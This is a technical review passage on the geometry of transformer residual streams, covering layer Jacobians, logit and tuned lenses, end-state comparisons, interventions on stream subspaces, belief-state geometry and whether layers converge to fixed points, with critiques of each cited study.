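Treating each layer as an Euler step gives stronger predictions than a general analogy with time. *Flowing Through Layers* (Fein-Ashley, 2025) considers the case where all N layers use the same map f, so each layer adds f(x)/N to the state x. The theorem assumes that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant K, moving the input by a distance s moves the output by at most K·s. As N grows, the states approach the solution of dx/dt = f(x), with an error proportional to 1/N.

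This is the standard theorem about Euler's method, and it applies to a transformer only if the transformer meets the theorem's conditions. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer and no factor of 1/N. Different weights are compatible with a differential equation if they change gradually with depth, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do. Fein-Ashley tested the convergence on a ten-dimensional linear system, not on a trained model. His f also takes only a single token's vector, although attention makes each token's update depend on other tokens.

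#### What opposed updates imply

Adjacent updates have a measured cosine of about −0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 102 degrees. If the two updates have equal length, their difference is 1.55 times as long as either one, so the velocity changes by more than its own size in a single step. The updates therefore can't be small steps along a smooth curve, which would be nearly parallel.

Steps that are too large could produce such reversals. For example, if dx/dt = −12x and x starts at 1, Euler's method with steps of 0.1 gives −0.2 and then 0.04, so the second step moves in the opposite direction to the first. The true solution is 0.30 after the first 0.1 and never crosses zero. A network that overshoots like this might still be useful, but the smooth equation would no longer describe its states.

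Under the earlier model, treating layers in groups would cancel most of the reversals but wouldn't produce a smooth path. In that model, each layer deletes temporary content from the previous one and lasting contributions are unrelated, so the cosine between neighbouring groups of four layers would be −0.07. For the groups to be parallel, lasting contributions would have to agree strongly over long stretches, but measured updates further apart are mostly at right angles or only partly aligned.

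Measurements of step size give the differential-equation view some support. Liu and colleagues found that the angle by which a middle layer of Pythia turns the residual stream falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. In the orthogonal-update baseline, the angle at a given relative depth falls only with the square root of the number of layers, so doubling the depth reduces it by about 29% rather than 50%. The Pythia result is closer to a fixed path divided into shorter steps. But shorter steps don't guarantee that neighbouring ones point the same way, and Patrawala and colleagues did not test Pythia.

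#### Whether differences die out

Fein-Ashley also considers when two nearby starting states draw together. His condition is

(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≤ λ · ‖x − y‖²

with a negative λ. For the exact differential equation, distances then shrink at least as fast as e^(λt). His proof of the same rate for separate layers contains an error. It uses the inequality 1 + 2λs + K²s² ≤ e^(2λs) for small steps s, which fails whenever K² is larger than 2λ². Distances still shrink if s is below 2|λ|/K², but possibly more slowly than he claims.

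Whether trained layers shrink differences is an empirical question, and their Jacobians help to answer it.

### How a layer transforms a small change

The Jacobian of a whole layer is J_l = I + R_l, where I comes from the skip connection and R_l is the Jacobian of the layer's update. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed these matrices for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and three training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, including its random starting weights. They used the last-token states of 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

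Automatic differentiation gives exact Jacobians, but Fernando and Guitchounts computed them in an artificial setting, passing each saved state through a layer without the other tokens. Attention then had to put all its weight on that token, whereas in normal use much of the weight goes elsewhere, often to position 0. The MLP also received a different state than it would in the full model. The Jacobians therefore omit how a change in the state affects which tokens receive attention.

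For most of the analysis, they averaged the 1,000 Jacobians at each layer. If a change has opposite effects in two texts, those effects can cancel out in the average.

#### Complex eigenvalues and non-normal matrices

Two small matrices show the properties that Fernando and Guitchounts measured:

| | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.5, 3 |
| Bottom row | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0.5 |
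| Eigenvalues | 0.8 + 0.6i and 0.8 − 0.6i | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Effect on (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (3, 0.5) |

Matrix A rotates every vector by 37 degrees without changing its length. No nonzero real vector keeps its direction, so the eigenvalues are complex. Their absolute value, 1, is the factor by which A scales length, and their angle gives the rotation.

B can lengthen a vector before shrinking it, even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5. It takes (0, 1) to (3, 0.5), which is about three times as long. Applying B again gives (3, 0.25), then (2.25, 0.125) and (1.5, 0.06). This growth is possible because B is non-normal, which means that it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The entry 3 adds three times the second coordinate to the first, and the eigenvalues don't depend on that entry.

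A rotation such as A is normal, since its complex eigenvectors are perpendicular. Rotation and non-normality are therefore different properties.

About 98% of the eigenvalues in the averaged Jacobians were complex. Fernando and Guitchounts take this as evidence that trained transformers carry information through rotating patterns, but random matrices have about the same share. A real matrix of width d with independent, normally distributed entries has about √(2d/π) real eigenvalues on average. For d = 4,096 this is 51, so almost 99% are complex. Adding the identity, as a residual connection does, shifts every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves its imaginary part unchanged, so the share stays the same. The 98% also includes eigenvalues with imaginary parts only slightly above a millionth, which would mean almost no rotation.

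#### From redirected changes to the identity

Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches perpendicular input directions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest, called the condition number, was about a million in Llama's first five layers, 100 to 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and 100,000 to a million after that. (This numbering starts at 0.)

Fernando and Guitchounts also compared the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the output directions where they end up. Their self-alignment score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 by chance in a stream of width 4,096:

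| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

They describe the early layers as dominated by rotation and the late ones as nearly symmetric. "Redirecting" is a better word than "rotation" for what the early layers do, because a pure rotation has a condition number of 1, meaning it stretches all directions equally.

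A direct measure of non-normality also falls with depth in Llama. The axes can be rotated so that a matrix has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros below it, as B already does. Everything above the diagonal is then the non-normal part. Its length as a share of the whole matrix's length falls from 0.91 to 0.47, or from 83% to 22% in squared length.

The identity accounts for much of the late symmetry. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed it, the self-alignment of R_l in Llama stayed below about 0.2 at every depth. The length of R_l relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 across the layers, so late layers look symmetric because the identity becomes more dominant. Their measurements support this explanation, although they say that removing the identity rules it out. The result also fits the earlier finding by Sun and colleagues that Jacobians approach the identity with depth.

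The untrained OLMo model helps separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. Its Jacobians were almost the identity after the first layer. Training lowered self-alignment mainly in the early and middle layers, so the model learned to redirect small changes there.

In the middle layers of Llama, 17% to 30% of the average Jacobian's eigenvalues had an absolute value above 1, and Fernando and Guitchounts found such eigenvalues at every depth. If every Jacobian shrank all changes, their average would too, and none of its eigenvalues could be that large. These layers therefore don't meet the condition for steadily shrinking differences, at least with one token at a time.

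#### Successive layers

If layers formed a close chain, each layer would write most strongly into the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 strongest output directions of each layer with the 64 strongest input directions of the next. The overlap was 1.05 times the chance level in Llama, 0.64 times in Gemma and 2.0 times in trained OLMo. After they removed the identity, the overlap was 1.2 times chance in Llama but 3.8 times in trained OLMo, with a peak in layers 6 to 14. In untrained OLMo, it was at chance both with and without the identity.

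They interpret the low values as support for the view that the stream is a shared workspace. The test counts against a strict chain through the strongest directions, but layers could still communicate through many weaker directions, or with layers further away. The result is also compatible with the finding that a layer partly cancels the previous update, because the Jacobian's strongest directions are those in which a small change would have the largest effect, and the updates that real texts produce may point in other directions.

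Fernando and Guitchounts also cite Aubry and colleagues, who found that singular directions align across layers in more than 30 models and that better alignment correlates with higher benchmark scores. The two analyses use different matrices and different definitions of alignment, so near-chance overlap on one measure doesn't mean that trained layers are uncoordinated in general.

#### Which coordinates a layer amplifies

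To connect the Jacobians with patterns of activity, Fernando and Guitchounts grouped coordinates whose values rise and fall together across texts, then tested whether each layer responds more strongly to coordinates that link several groups. In OLMo, no layer did before training, but 14 of 32 did at the middle checkpoint and 24 did at the last. In Gemma, four layers amplified the linking coordinates and 13 weakened them.

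The number of layers showing the effect depends heavily on how one forms the groups. For Llama, the main method found the effect in 16 of 32 layers, while another found it in only one. The same methods found it in no layer of untrained OLMo, which is stronger evidence than any of these counts. The groups explained part of the Jacobians even before training, so group structure alone isn't evidence of learning.

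### The narrowing of small changes across the network

Multiplying the Jacobians of all layers gives a linear estimate of how a small change in the embedding affects the final state. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how many directions dominate this product with the effective rank:

p_i = σ_i² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where σ_i are the singular values. If k directions are stretched equally and all others vanish, the effective rank is k.

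In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the full product. The full product's effective rank was 5.9 in Gemma, and in OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards. Training therefore causes most of the narrowing in OLMo, though Fernando and Guitchounts overstate the measured drop as two orders of magnitude when it is about eightfold. The true drop may be larger, because they kept only 512 directions while multiplying the matrices, so the untrained value could not exceed 512.

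They also cite Golden, who froze the nonlinear parts of Llama 3.2 3B and found even fewer dominant directions, between one and three. Golden defines rank differently, but the agreement makes it less likely that the narrowing comes only from averaging Jacobians or feeding in one token at a time.

#### Removing the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts then tested what causes the narrowing. They wrote each averaged Jacobian in triangular form, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal, and multiplied everything above the diagonal by a factor c. Setting c = 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, while c = 0 makes it normal without changing its eigenvalues.

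For B, this means multiplying the entry 3 by c. At c = 1, B scales one direction by 3.08 and the other by 0.08, so its effective rank is 1.01. At c = 0, it scales both by 0.5, and the effective rank is 2. This effect is unsurprising for a single matrix, because normal matrices have the least uneven singular values of all matrices with the same eigenvalues. In a product of many matrices, the result also depends on how the directions that each matrix stretches or shrinks line up with those of the others.

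Two controls changed the non-normal part in other ways. One replaced it with a random matrix of equal size. The other kept its values but put each layer's matrix in a random set of axes. The effective rank of the full product was:

| Model | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | Random replacement | Random axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 216 | 16.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349 | 305 |
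| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | – | – |

(The unchanged values for OLMo and Llama differ slightly from the earlier ones, 42 and 6.7.)

The non-normal part clearly contributes to the narrowing in all three models. Fernando and Guitchounts say that removing it largely eliminates the bottleneck. This describes OLMo well, where the effective rank returns almost to its untrained value. In Llama, the effective rank rises only to 45, about 1% of the stream's width, so the eigenvalues and axes must still produce strong narrowing without the non-normal part.

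The controls show that the size of the non-normal part isn't enough to explain the effect. In OLMo, the trained axes are also essential, while in Llama random axes preserve most of the narrowing. The random replacement is a less clean test than Fernando and Guitchounts suggest, because adding a full random matrix generally changes the eigenvalues, which they say are preserved.

Repeating the experiment on R_l and then adding the identity back gave almost the same results. The layers' learned response therefore contributes to the narrowing, which isn't an artefact of including the skip connection in the calculation.

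#### Why a low effective rank need not limit information

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the bottleneck limits how many independent features can pass from the embedding to the output, but this doesn't follow, because effective rank mostly reflects the strongest directions. Suppose a map stretches seven of 4,096 directions by a factor of 300 and leaves the other 4,089 unchanged. Its effective rank is about 7.6, yet one can recover the input exactly. Weakly transmitted directions would be lost only if rounding, interference or the final readout made them unusable.

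A Jacobian also describes small changes around one state. The map from a number θ to the point (cos θ, sin θ) has local rank 1, because a small change in θ moves the output along a single direction. But that direction varies from point to point, and the outputs form a circle, which needs two coordinates. Even one number can distinguish many inputs if each input gives it a different value. Changing a word replaces one embedding with another, which may be much too large a change for the local estimate.

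The product also excludes everything that attention brings in from earlier positions, because it starts from the last token's embedding and multiplies Jacobians computed with no other tokens present. A model can be insensitive to small changes in the last token's embedding and still use a great deal of information from the thousand tokens before it.

Researchers could test the proposed limit by computing the product separately for each text, with its full context, and checking whether the strongest directions differ between texts. They could also remove the weakly transmitted directions from early states. If predictions barely changed across many kinds of text, the narrow product would be much stronger evidence of a limit on what the model uses.

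## What the intermediate states say about the output

Lenses, such as the logit lens used in the earlier experiments, turn an intermediate state directly into a next-token prediction, which a Jacobian doesn't provide.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It treats an intermediate state as if it were the last one:

softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

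For the toy stream and its two tokens, the logit lens gives token A a probability of 85% at the embedding, 15% after layer 1, 78% after layer 2 and 64% at the end. The first and last predictions agree only because layer 2 reversed layer 1's change, so an early match with the final answer doesn't mean the answer held through the layers in between.

In Llama 3.1 70B, logit-lens predictions start to approach the final answer around the middle of the network, but in many models they stay poor until much later. Earlier layers may hold useful content in directions that the unembedding barely reads, a mismatch that Lombardo and colleagues call representational drift. The tuned lens corrects for it with a learned matrix A_l and vector b_l for each layer:

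h̃_l = (I + A_l) · h_l + b_l

prediction = softmax(W_U · Norm(h̃_l))

To train the lens, researchers run the unchanged model on ordinary text and save its states and final predictions. They then adjust A_l and b_l to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. If A_l and b_l are both zero, the lens is the same as the logit lens.

Neither lens shows that the model uses the prediction the lens decodes. A trained lens can exploit any correlation between a state and the output. After "San", for example, it could learn to predict "Francisco" from the embedding alone, before the first layer. Later layers may still compute the output from other information.

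Erasing the readable content and rerunning the later layers is a better test, but the skip connection carries early content straight to the unembedding, so erasing that content can change the output even if no later layer reads it. To show that later layers use the content, researchers would also have to check whether those layers' updates change.

### Three phases of next-token prediction

Lombardo and colleagues used tuned lenses to study where the predictive content lies. They trained lenses for eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 226 million tokens. For each layer, they took the input directions that A_l changes most and measured how much these directions overlap with those of the next layer. The overlap rises in early layers, stays nearly level through the middle and falls near the end. They divide the network at the two bends in this curve:

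| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Tuned lens ranks the final token first | 20% of positions, rising to 35% | Rises to about 56% | Continues to rise |
| Logit lens ranks the final token first | About 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |
| Effective rank of the states | Rises | Mostly stable | Falls |
| Updates | Nearly at right angles to the state | Closest to right angles in seven of eight models | Up to ten times longer, with a lower rank in seven of eight |

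Lombardo and colleagues interpret the first phase as placing several candidate tokens in overlapping directions, the second as raising one candidate above the rest, and the third as writing it where the unembedding can read it. In deeper models, the middle phase takes up most of the extra layers, growing by 0.89 layers for each layer added in Qwen and 0.62 in OLMo. The first and last phases grow much more slowly. This conflicts with the idea that a deeper model is an evenly stretched version of a shallower one, which would require all three phases to lengthen in proportion.

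The boundaries are less firm than the names suggest. The detection method looks for one bend in each half of the network, so it would divide any single-humped curve into three phases. The tuned lens's accuracy rises smoothly across both boundaries. The fall in overlap near the end could also have a simpler cause. Late states need little correction, so A_l becomes small, and its strongest directions can vary from layer to layer without much effect on the prediction. The overlap measure ignores the size of A_l, so it can't show whether this is happening.

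The evidence for early candidates is also indirect. Some of the 20% accuracy at the start may come from common word pairs, and a lens trained on the embedding would show how much. Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene on the states, and they acknowledge that their interpretation rests on correlations. They also averaged the absolute value of the cosine between update and state, which hides the change described earlier from updates that oppose the state to updates that strengthen it.

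### Comparing a state with many possible end states

In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) compared intermediate states with real final states instead of training a lens. They ran 1,024 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long, through six models: Gemma 2B and 7B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They collected the final state at the last token of each passage into a bank. At every layer, they measured the distance from a passage's current state to its own final state and to the 1,023 others. They counted any other final state that was closer than the passage's own as a competitor.

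From the first layer onward, intermediate states in all six models were closer to their own end state than to the average alternative, whether Mudarisov and colleagues used straight-line distance or cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). But by straight-line distance, five models still had hundreds of individual competitors through much of the network before the number fell sharply. Gemma 7B reached a small set earlier.

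Addition alone would produce the early preference, because a text's end state is the sum of its current state and the later updates. In the orthogonal-update baseline with 32 layers, h_1 has a cosine of √(1/32), or 0.18, with h_32. If different texts have unrelated updates, the cosine between h_1 and another text's end state is close to zero. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.18 is eleven standard deviations from zero, so probably none of the 1,023 alternatives would have a cosine that high.

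The large number of remaining competitors is therefore more informative than the preference. Many competitors remain either because early content makes up a much smaller share of the final state than in the baseline, or because final states differ from one another along far fewer directions. If they differed along only 30 directions, a cosine of 0.18 would leave about 170 competitors.

One test supports the second explanation for some models. Mudarisov and colleagues fitted several distributions to the end states alone, then used artificial banks drawn from these distributions to predict the number of competitors on new passages. For Gemma 7B, predictions from a bank spread evenly over all directions were off by a factor of about 80 on average, compared with about 1.3 for a distribution that matched the uneven spread of the real end states. In Llama 3 8B, however, the uneven distribution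 barely improved the predictions.

#### What the early preference contains

Part of the early preference comes from the current token. Mudarisov and colleagues collected another 2,000 passages, 40 for each of 50 common final tokens, and compared each passage only with others that ended in the same token. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 36% of the alternatives that ended in the same token were competitors at the first layer, compared with 6% of those that ended in other tokens. In Gemma 7B, the figures were 25% and 6%. Leaving out end states from the same document made little difference.

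Among passages with the same final token, a passage's own end state was still closer on average than the others'. It also remained closer by cosine distance when Mudarisov and colleagues removed the token's embedding direction from the states. They take this as evidence that the wider context contributes. That seems right, but any passage-specific information that layer 1 adds and later layers preserve would have the same effect, even if it was irrelevant to the next token.

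In all six models, end states that favoured less likely tokens tended to lie further away in cosine distance. The correlation between cosine distance and the KL divergence of the predictions ranged from 0.25 in Mistral to 0.63 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, so distance accounts for 6% to 40% of the variance in how much the outputs differ.

#### When later layers reverse a preference

In the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, states turned toward their end states while the straight-line distance barely changed. Let s be the length of the state divided by the length of its end state, and c their cosine. The squared distance, in units of the end state's squared length, is

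s² + 1 − 2sc

With s = 0.4 and c = 0.2, this is 1. With s = 0.8 and c = 0.4, it is still 1, because the extra length cancels the gain from doubling the cosine.

Mudarisov and colleagues also found that later layers can undo earlier exclusions. By cosine distance, some end states that had been further away than the intermediate state's own end state at one layer became competitors at a later layer. This happened even while the average number of competitors was falling, and it persisted across many layers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. By straight-line distance, it was rare through much of the network.

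A layer can move a state's direction closer to that of its own end state while moving it even closer to that of another. In two dimensions, suppose the state's own end state points along (1, 0), and two alternatives, P and Q, point along (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). The state (1, 2) is closer in direction to P than to its own end state, but farther from Q than from either. An update of (1, −4) moves it to (2, −2), which raises its cosine with its own end state from 0.45 to 0.71. It is now closer to its own end state than to P, but closest to Q.

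On a straight path to its own end state, a state that has stopped favouring the alternative can't start favouring it again. The difference between the state's dot products with the two end directions changes at a constant rate, and at the finish it can't favour the alternative. So the new entries rule out a straight path, unless they are near-ties that rounding could reverse.

But a sum of unrelated updates doesn't follow a straight path either, since it turns by about 90 degrees at each layer. The reversals are evidence against steady convergence along a line, but plain addition could also produce them. They don't show that the model keeps a list of candidates and compares them. Mudarisov and colleagues did not intervene on the model, but they suggest changing states near a reversal to see whether the predicted token changes.

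### A narrow output-related region and the rest of the stream

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, did intervene, after splitting each state into four perpendicular parts:

1. The output direction is the unembedding row of the token that the model finally ranks first.
2. The leading slice contains the 2 to 12 remaining directions along which the prompts differ most.
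3. The second slice contains the next 4 to 16 such directions.
4. The remainder contains everything else, more than 99% of the stream's dimensions.

Guda calls the first three parts together the prediction interface. The study covered 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the variance in the leading slice was equivalent to about four equally strong directions for 224 prompts built from 14 short-answer questions. This number did not increase with the stream's width, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. It varied with the type of prompt, averaging 13.6 for story openings.

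The way this region was constructed doesn't justify calling it output-related, because only the output direction comes from the unembedding. Guda chose the two slices by how much the prompts vary along them after removing the output direction, which lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. Removing it changes those axes very little, so the slices must be close to the ordinary principal components. The small number of directions is also unsurprising, since the averages for 14 questions can differ along at most 13. In a stream this wide, a random direction would also be nearly perpendicular to the main axes, so the angle doesn't show that models keep the output direction separate from other variation.

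#### Disturbing each part

The interventions provide better evidence. At about 70% of the network's depth, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one part of the state at every generated token. Ten instruction-tuned models continued 80 story openings:

| Rotated directions | Unchanged tokens before the first difference (mean) | First token changed | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
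| Leading slice (12) | 1.2 | 64% | 42% |
| Second slice (16) | 5.6 | 28% | 9% |
| Strongest directions of the remainder (33–51) | 6.5 | 23% | 7% |

Rotating the leading slice often made a model abandon the story for writing advice or comments on grammar. Rotating the second slice usually made it tell a different story. Rotating 12 random directions had weaker effects and changed the kind of response in 1.5% of cases.

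The leading slice clearly affects the next token, but its relation to the output may not be the reason. The slice has the largest variation by construction, so rotating it probably moves the state furthest. The random control used the same number of directions but may not have moved the state as far. The earlier experiments with GPT-2 show how much the distance moved can change a comparison.

The remainder also matters, although it has little direct effect on the final scores. When Guda scrambled its coordinates at about 12% of depth but kept its length, the KL divergence from the original prediction averaged 2.8. Halving its length gave only 0.047, close to the 0.052 from rotating the few directions of the leading slice. Guda concludes that direction matters more than length. But scrambling moves the remainder by √2 times its length, while halving moves it by only half its length, so the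 first change is almost three times as large. Normalisation would also offset much of the halving.

In another test, Guda replaced the remainder at about 70% of depth with its value from the previous token. In all ten models, every continuation had changed by the second generated token. Since the remainder makes up almost the whole state, this replacement is close to giving the later layers the previous token's state. In a more specific test, Guda rotated only the directions along which the remainder changed most during generation (64 directions in nine of the ten models). The output became degenerate or incoherent in 92% of cases, compared with 4% to 9% for the parts in the table. Content that has little influence on the immediate readout can therefore be essential for producing text.

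Models recovered from some disturbances. A single rotation of the leading slice of the state, at about 12% of depth, turned that slice about 102 degrees from its original direction. By the second-last layer, the difference was below 2 degrees in the seven models without expert routing. Later updates would dilute the change even without any repair. But in the orthogonal-update baseline, turning the whole state by 102 degrees after layer 4 of 32 still leaves a difference of about 32 degrees near the end. This suggests that the models either respond actively to the rotation or have much larger late updates than the baseline.

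### Where the boundaries lie

The studies place their boundaries differently, partly because only some of them divide the network by depth:

| Study | Measure | Position of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lombardo and colleagues | Directions that the tuned lens corrects most | 20% and 79% of depth on average |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Compression and attention patterns | Last phase begins at about 85% |
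| Hu and colleagues, instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 | Cosine of updates with the stream | Turns positive at 69–75% |
| Hu and colleagues, same models | KL divergence of the logit lens | Halves at 82–93% |
| Mudarisov and colleagues | Number of competing end states | Varies with the model and distance measure |
| Guda | Variation across prompts | No boundary in depth; the same four parts at every layer |

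Several measures change in the last third of the layers, where updates also grow longer, but the exact layer depends on the measure. This fits several gradual changes better than a switch between distinct stages of computation.

### Belief states: a shape predicted in advance

Nobody knows how the states should be arranged for ordinary text, so researchers have to interpret the geometry after measuring it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial data for which the arrangement can be derived from theory beforehand.

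The data came from hidden Markov models. Such a process is in one of several hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. For example, one process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer sees only the digits and has to work out the position in the pattern.

A belief state is the observer's probability for each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T^(x) holds the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another, the belief after seeing x is

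η′ = ηT^(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT^(x))

At the start, each position has probability 1/3. The first digit is the fixed 1 with probability 1/3 and a random 1 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. So after a first digit of 1, the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a second 1 follows, it must be the random digit, so the observer knows the next digit is 0.

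The observer's beliefs contain more information than the next-token prediction. Both at the start and after the digits 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after 01 the observer knows the position exactly, and therefore knows the two digits that will follow the random one. A model that kept only the probability of the next token would lose this information and predict later tokens less accurately.

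#### The fractal and the linear fit

The main test used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token has its own rule for updating beliefs, and applying these rules repeatedly in different orders produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with a stream of width 64 to predict the next token. They then fitted a linear map from its final states a to the correct beliefs b:

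b ≈ Wa + c

The fitted points closely reproduced the predicted fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it. The fit also held on the 80% of data not used to find the map. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression couldn't create the fractal from unrelated states.

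#### Beliefs spread over several layers

A second process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. The linear fit failed at every individual layer, including the last, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one long vector. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

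They explain that the last layer needs to keep only what helps predict the next token, so the model can discard other distinctions before then. Joining layers probably helps because the stream is additive. A linear map that receives every state can subtract neighbouring ones to recover each update, including content that a later layer removed. But the map also has several times as many inputs, so testing it on held-out data is more important.

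#### Extensions and limits

Shai and colleagues report that a follow-up project by Keenan Pepper found the same belief geometry in recurrent neural networks, so the geometry doesn't depend on attention. Guda suggests that the slowly and quickly changing parts of the remainder in large models could correspond to an accumulated belief and its update. This is speculation because the correct beliefs for natural text are unknown.

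The experiments used only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the number of hidden states would exceed the width of any residual stream, so a model would have to compress its beliefs, and the theory doesn't yet explain how. A hand-built transformer solves the second task perfectly without the linear arrangement, so the arrangement isn't logically necessary. Shai and colleagues tested whether the resulting beliefs can be read from the trained networks, but not whether the networks actually carry out the belief update.

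### Order at each depth and laws between depths

The belief equation updates the belief from one token to the next and has no term for the layer number. It predicts how the states of different texts should be arranged once the network has processed them, but not which layer performs which part of the computation. In the second process, no single layer contains the full arrangement.

Lenses and end-state comparisons can show that layer 20 separates texts by their likely continuations better than layer 10 does, but very different updates could lead from one arrangement to the other. Evidence for a law relating states at different depths would require a rule that predicts the updates, on texts and layers not used to fit it, more accurately than assuming that the state stays the same.

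## Whether layers converge on a fixed point

"Convergence" across layers can refer to the state itself, its direction or the prediction, and one of these can settle while another keeps changing. Some researchers say that late layers in ordinary language models barely change the state because it has reached a fixed point, which would be the simplest rule for how states change with depth.

### What can settle

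A literal fixed point h* satisfies F(h*) = h* for a single map F. Suppose F is a contraction, which means that it brings any two states closer together by at least a factor q below 1. Repeating F then leads from every starting state to the same h*. After a step of length s, the remaining distance is at most

s · q / (1 − q)

This is s for q = 0.5 but 99s for q = 0.99, so a short step doesn't show that the fixed point is near unless we know q.

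An ordinary transformer applies a different function at each layer, but one could assume that its late layers all leave the same state unchanged. Their updates would then have to shrink toward zero as the residual stream approached that state.

The direction of the state can settle even if its length keeps growing. If every layer adds the same vector u, the updates never shrink, but after many layers the state is almost a multiple of u, so its normalised copy hardly changes. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) formalises this as a joint fixed point, where the map still changes the state but a later step, such as normalisation, gives the same output for the old and new states.

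Finally, the prediction can settle. This is the weakest claim, especially if it refers only to the top token. In the toy stream, token A leads after both layer 2 and layer 3, although its probability falls from 78% to 64% and the state turns by 10 degrees. A settled prediction at one position doesn't mean the state there is finished, because later tokens may still use it through attention.

A nonzero fixed point fixes the direction and the prediction too, but neither of those implies a fixed point.

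### Refinement in image networks

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, turned the refinement account that Greff and colleagues had proposed for image networks into a claim about the loss. Let ℒ(h) be the loss if the final classifier read the state h. For a small update Δ,

ℒ(h + Δ) ≈ ℒ(h) + Δ · ∇ℒ(h)

where the gradient ∇ℒ(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training should therefore favour updates whose dot product with the gradient is negative.

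Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between updates and gradients in four networks trained on CIFAR-10. The cosine was negative for every block and more negative for later ones. In the last block of a 110-layer network, it was about −0.1. That is about six standard deviations below the average of zero for random directions in the block's 4,096-entry state, but only 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient.

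This result doesn't favour refinement over accumulation, because a layer that adds entirely new, useful information also lowers the loss. The same goes for the tuned-lens finding that updates in language models nearly always point in a direction that reduces prediction error.

Early and late blocks differed more clearly in the size of their updates. In two networks with few other layers to transform the image, the first block changed the state by up to twice the state's own length, and removing that block ruined the network's performance. Most later blocks changed the state much less, and removing any one of them had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks build new representations and later ones refine them.

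#### Running the same block again

They also point out that a truly iterative procedure has to apply the same function each time. To test this, they ran the last block of the 110-layer network 20 more times. The activations exploded, so they scaled down the block's output. The loss then fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010 on the training images but rose on the test images.

Accuracy improved from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction. There were only about 51 of these, so the gain is roughly five images. If the state had been at a fixed point of the last block, repeating the block would have changed nothing, even without scaling.

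In another experiment, they trained networks that reused one set of weights from the fifth block of each stage onward. Simple sharing again made activations explode and led to worse validation results than a 38-layer network with about as many parameters. Giving each repetition its own normalisation, with a small initial scale factor, improved the shared network. Its test error was then 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for a 110-layer network without sharing. Repeating a map can therefore work well, but designing and training the network for it helps.

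### Removing, swapping and repeating layers

Removing a single layer also usually does little harm to a language model. An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other layer barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except when the changes were at the ends of the network. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting, which Lad and colleagues take as evidence that the order of some operations doesn't matter.

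Small updates alone could produce this result. Let f and g be the updates of two neighbouring layers, with Jacobians J_f and J_g. The usual order gives h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)), and the swapped order gives h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)). To a first approximation, the two results differ by

J_g · f(h) − J_f · g(h)

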